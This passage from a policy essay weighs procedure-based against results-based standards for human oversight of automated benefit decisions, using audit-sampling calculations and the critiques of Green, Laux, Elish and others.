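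Under another method, in the ISO/IEC specification, the organisation must name the stakeholders who took part in its decision, and they must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system works. This could give claimants a real say, but the clause doesn't specify what happens if the stakeholders are dissatisfied. It also doesn't specify how to choose them, so the agency could consult only its own managers and a friendly charity.

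A citizens' panel avoids some of this because its members are ordinary people, chosen to reflect the population and briefed for several days before they decide. In 2019, two such juries in the UK, each with 18 members, compared three AI systems that differed in how accurate they were and how well they could explain their decisions. The juries preferred accuracy to explanations in two medical examples, but gave explanations equal or greater weight in two non-medical ones. This shows that people without technical training can make this kind of choice, and that they may want different measures in different settings. But the juries' conclusions were advisory, and no law or standard on automated decisions seems to have taken its threshold from a panel.

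The agency could ask a panel how many extra errors it would accept to narrow the gap by one point. Any answer above 10 would favour Y over X, since Y leaves 40 more errors than X but a gap 4 points narrower. An answer above about 23 would also favour Y over Z, even if Z's extra hours cost nothing. The panel's answer might depend on the wording of the briefing, however. The same results could be described as "forty more errors", which sounds like a reason to reject Y, or as "forty more immigrants receive the money they are owed", which sounds like a reason to choose it.

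## Should a standard prescribe procedures or results?

A standard can require an agency to follow set procedures for oversight, or to show that its oversight reduces errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each. A checklist of procedures is simple, but oversight that passes it may still be ineffective. An empirical test can measure effectiveness, but it takes more resources and depends on the setting. It is also unclear how often an organisation should have to repeat the test.

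### Two clauses for the benefits agency

A clause on procedure might read:

> The agency shall assign a trained overseer to every claim, allow at least six minutes for each review, and give the overseer authority to change any decision before the letter goes out.

A clause on results might read:

> Each year, the decisions sent out after review shall contain fewer errors than the system's own decisions. The agency shall show this with 95 per cent confidence.

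An auditor could check the procedure clause in a day or two. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which pairs the Act's duties with ways to verify them, suggests steps such as confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time. At the agency, the auditor would reverse a dummy refusal, see whether the letter changed, and compare the training records and time stamps with the clause. A second auditor would probably reach the same verdict. But overseers A and B would both pass, even though A removes 110 errors and B adds 192.

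To check the results clause, the auditor needs to know the right answers only for the decisions that the overseer changed. The errors A missed don't affect the comparison, because the system would have made them anyway. Review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right, so the auditor could investigate a random 200 of A's 490 overrides. If at least 113 were right, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that most of A's overrides were right. A, whose overrides are right 61 per cent of the time, would pass more than nine times in ten, while B, at 30 per cent, would almost never pass. If each investigation took two hours (an invented figure), the audit would take 400 hours, compared with 1,000 for the reviews themselves.

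An overseer who made only five overrides all year, all correct, would also pass the results clause, because guessing would get all five right only 3 per cent of the time. The other 495 errors would remain uncorrected. The clause would therefore need a minimum, such as removing at least 50 errors from every 10,000 claims through review. The auditor could estimate the number removed from the same sample by subtracting wrong overrides from right ones.

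### Why prescribe procedures?

Small organisations often can't produce enough evidence to pass a test of results. At a council that decides 500 claims a year, an overseer as good as A would make about 25 overrides. At least 18 would have to be right to reach 95 per cent confidence. The overseer would get that many right less than one time in five, so the council would usually fail the test even though its oversight worked.

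A standard can also prescribe procedures where nobody can establish the right answer, as in much of hiring. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) thinks it reasonable to demand evidence where people agree on a benchmark, such as avoiding deaths and injuries. For fundamental rights, people first have to agree on what a good outcome is, and Laux warns that a written justification could create an illusion of certainty about that outcome.

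The procedure clause also offers more legal certainty, because the agency can find out before launch whether it complies. The agency could fail the results clause without any change in its overseers. Once the system's error rate falls below about 3.2 per cent, A starts to do more harm than good, so the agency could pass the results clause one year, install better software and fail the next.

These advantages help explain why lawmakers like human oversight. In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) calls it an attractive safeguard for the law because it is easy to implement and observe. Koulu worries that oversight will become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

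### Why test results?

A test of results would make it harder to pass off a token reviewer as a safeguard. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use that word, modelled on "greenwashing", for describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safer. They suggest asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, makes a similar point about Article 14 of the AI Act. The article requires people to be *able* to override a system, but a regulator can mostly observe only that someone was assigned and trained, which Bauer calls a poor proxy. (Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.)

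A results clause also leaves the agency free to find a better method. In the earlier example with the teaching-video rates, overseers who reviewed only the 1,000 least certain claims left 384 errors, compared with 1,230 when they reviewed every claim. The procedure clause would forbid this selective review because it requires six minutes on every claim. A clause that required explanations or warnings about automation bias could also make agencies spend money on measures with little evidence that they work.

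If better software made the agency fail, the failure would be useful to know about, because it could show that A should override only on stronger evidence, or stop reviewing claims that the system almost always gets right.

### Green's challenge

Green argues that most oversight rules rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the rules require. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight guidance documents, and ten documents about controversial risk assessments in US criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them into three groups.

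| What the documents emphasise | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction, and most high-stakes public systems already involve a person |
| Preserving human discretion | 14 | People tend to override in the wrong cases |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | None has a test for "meaningful", and the usual ingredients either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

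(The numbers don't show how common each approach is, since Green did not draw a random sample. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and added documents about two US tools that were notably controversial.)

Green cites evidence that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In several US jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also notes that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

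Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

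His second complaint is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. He says officials who distrust an algorithm enough to expect frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Even perfect oversight would not address the objection that police should not use facial recognition at all, and it would make that objection harder to argue because the system would make fewer mistakes.

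Green proposes that an agency prove its case before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. It would first write a report on two questions.

Some uses of algorithms would be banned outright. Otherwise, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People alone should decide when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The algorithm can make most of the decisions when they need little discretion and it is trustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should contribute only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

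Developers would run laboratory tests of whether people can oversee the system, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would also plan how to monitor its overseers after launch.

The report would then need approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's approval before using it.

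The evidence supports a milder claim than Green's, that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well but an agency has no good reason to assume that its own staff can. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and one in ten bail judges improved on the algorithm. The milder claim is still enough to justify putting the burden of proof on the agency.

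The proposal also has weaknesses. Overseers could pass a laboratory test, where errors are common, but miss more errors in real claims. Approval by a council is also a procedure, and councillors could approve a report with little evidence without scrutiny, much as an overseer might approve a claim. When Green wrote, he found no policy that required anyone to test people and algorithms together before use. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias may be a first step toward such a requirement.

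### When a measure becomes a target

People who have to meet a target may do so in ways that defeat its purpose, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, Green cites European and British guidance suggesting that a decision may count as solely automated if the person agrees with the system too often. This gives organisations a reason to want a higher override rate.

Suppose the agency set a quota of 800 overrides for every 10,000 claims. A, who now makes 490, could reach 800 by acting on weaker evidence. A would then correct 366 errors instead of 300, but would also overturn 434 correct decisions instead of 190. The agency would issue about 568 wrong decisions, more than if it used the system alone. This estimate assumes the bell curves of signal detection theory. If A instead made up the shortfall with random overrides at the end of the year, the agency would issue about 687 wrong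 decisions.

Pairing the measures would expose both tactics. Only 46 per cent of A's overrides would be right in the first case and 38 per cent in the second, so A would fail a rule requiring more than half to be right. A hit rate should be paired with a false-alarm rate for the same reason. The auditor should also choose the files at random, so that overseers can't save their best work for the files they expect to be checked.

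Paired measures can't protect work that no one measures. An overseer judged on hits and false alarms has little reason to phone a claimant or explain a refusal clearly. Setting the target for the agency instead of for each employee would help, though managers may still apply it to individual staff.

### Who checks the overseers, and who gets the blame?

Laux accepts that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrows from democratic theory the idea of building institutions around distrust. He proposes six principles for checking both overseers such as A and the auditors and appeal bodies that review decisions afterwards:

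- **Justification:** the organisation shows with evidence that its overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win repeat business.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bad motives to prevail.
- **Limited powers:** no oversight body has a monopoly, and others have the skill to check it.
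- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal, and in some cases sue.
- **Transparency:** the organisation publishes how oversight works and how well overseers performed in tests.

These principles can conflict, since an auditor who moves on every few years has less time to learn how a system works. They can also take a lot of staff time. Laux argues that if the AI Act's requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match is meant to improve accuracy, the Act should add a third, because two are too few to pool their judgements. A calculation for the benefits agency supports him. If two overseers as good as A both had to agree before overriding, the agency would issue about 324 wrong decisions. With three overseers and a majority vote, it would issue about 187. But three overseers would need 3,000 hours, and the gain would shrink if they tended to make the same mistakes.

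Laux's most practical suggestion for standards is mandatory disclosure of overseers' performance. This would give the public results without forcing a committee to choose a pass mark. Judging by New York's hiring audits, disclosure would work only if the standard also specified how to measure performance and which data to use.

Some of Laux's checks could put blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology.

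Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on misleading readings. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

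Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Either clause could leave the overseer at the benefits agency with the blame. Under the procedure clause, managers could answer a complaint by saying that the overseer had training, authority and six minutes. Under the results clause, they could discipline B for poor overrides even if a confusing screen caused them. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so.

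Laux suggests considering liability for overseers who fail intentionally or through negligence. That seems fair only if the overseer had the time, information and authority to do better, so the agency should have to show that they did before blaming them. The duty to meet the standard should stay with the agency.

### What error rates leave out

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A person may also be there to give reasons for decisions, protect dignity, be accountable, or take over if the system breaks down, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*. Koulu adds that people value a fair procedure partly because they meet a human being and feel heard. Koulu also cites the view that even delays in a court case may be useful, because they give the judge time to use discretion.

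This is a good reason not to judge all human involvement by its error rate, but it doesn't excuse oversight that fails to catch errors. A claimant gains no dignity when B wrongly reverses a grant, or when someone clicks "confirm" without reading the file. The agency could also have one person check decisions for errors and another meet claimants who want a hearing.

Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of people and software instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop". A standard could first require the agency to state which purpose each person serves, then test for that purpose. The test for error-checking would be the audit of overrides. For hearings, an auditor could check whether claimants got one, whether the official had power to change the decision, and whether the letter addressed their points. To test whether staff could take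 over, the agency could switch off the software for a day and count how many claims staff decided correctly.

### Combining the two

A standard could apply procedures to everyone and add performance tests for the riskiest uses. The procedures should include keeping the records that a later test needs, above all the system's original output alongside the final decision. For the benefits agency, the division might look like this:

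| When | What happens | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Trained users try the software on claims with known answers | Supplier |
| Always | The agency provides authority, training and time, and keeps logs | Agency |
| Every year | An auditor investigates 200 random overrides | Agency |
| After a major software update | Users repeat the trial | Supplier |
| After a serious incident or a large change in workload | The auditor repeats the yearly test early | Agency |

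A yearly test suits an agency with 490 overrides a year, but the council with 25 would need eight years to collect 200. If it joined 19 similar councils that use the same software, they would have about 490 overrides to sample from, and each would pay for 20 hours of investigation. But the result would describe the whole group, so a council with poor overseers might go unnoticed.

Testing only after an incident would be cheaper, but by then somebody has suffered, and many errors are never discovered. The override rate is a poor target but could serve as an early warning. If A's rate suddenly fell from 4.9 to 2 per cent, A might have stopped reading the files, or the software might have improved. Either would be a reason to test again.

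If organisations choose their own auditors, they may choose lenient ones. A regulator could assign the auditor and charge the organisation a fee.

Bauer suggests another way to make someone pay for bad results. A supplier that promises capable human backup would pledge to compensate the client if it failed. The pledge has to be large because failures are hard to prove:

pledge ≥ loss / probability of proving the failure

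Suppose the agency bought oversight as a service. If each failure cost it €1,000 and it could prove one failure in four, the supplier would have to pledge €4,000 per proven failure for the agency to recover its losses on average. But a court might enforce only the actual loss of €1,000. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserving human capability as an interest that could justify a larger payment.

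### When nobody can review in time

Some decisions, such as blocking a suspicious card payment, have to take effect before anyone could read them. Laux points out that people can oversee a fully automated system only before it starts or after it has decided. A standard should therefore set its requirements at those two points, and should not let an organisation say that a person reviews each decision such a system makes.

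Before launch, the performance test should cover the software itself, including its error rates for different groups. A named person should set and justify the cut-offs, such as how suspicious a payment must look before the software blocks it. Laux notes that this choice influences every later decision.

After launch, staff should check a random sample quickly enough to limit the damage, and the system should stop if they find too many errors. Suppose the agency's software decides 20,000 emergency payments a day, 1 per cent of them wrongly, and staff check 300 of the day's decisions. On average, they would find three errors a day. If the agency stopped the system whenever they found nine or more, it would have a false alarm about once every nine months. If the error rate jumped to 5 per cent, the first day's check would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping the system. At six minutes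 each, the checks would take 30 hours of staff time a day.

By then, about 1,000 wrong decisions would have gone out. This may be tolerable if claimants can reach someone with the power to correct a decision and the agency can send missing money the next day, but not if the harm is permanent. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. Where harm would be permanent, a standard should require the organisation to slow the system down until a person can review its decisions in time, and to show that the review works. If the organisation can't do both, it shouldn't use the system for those decisions.
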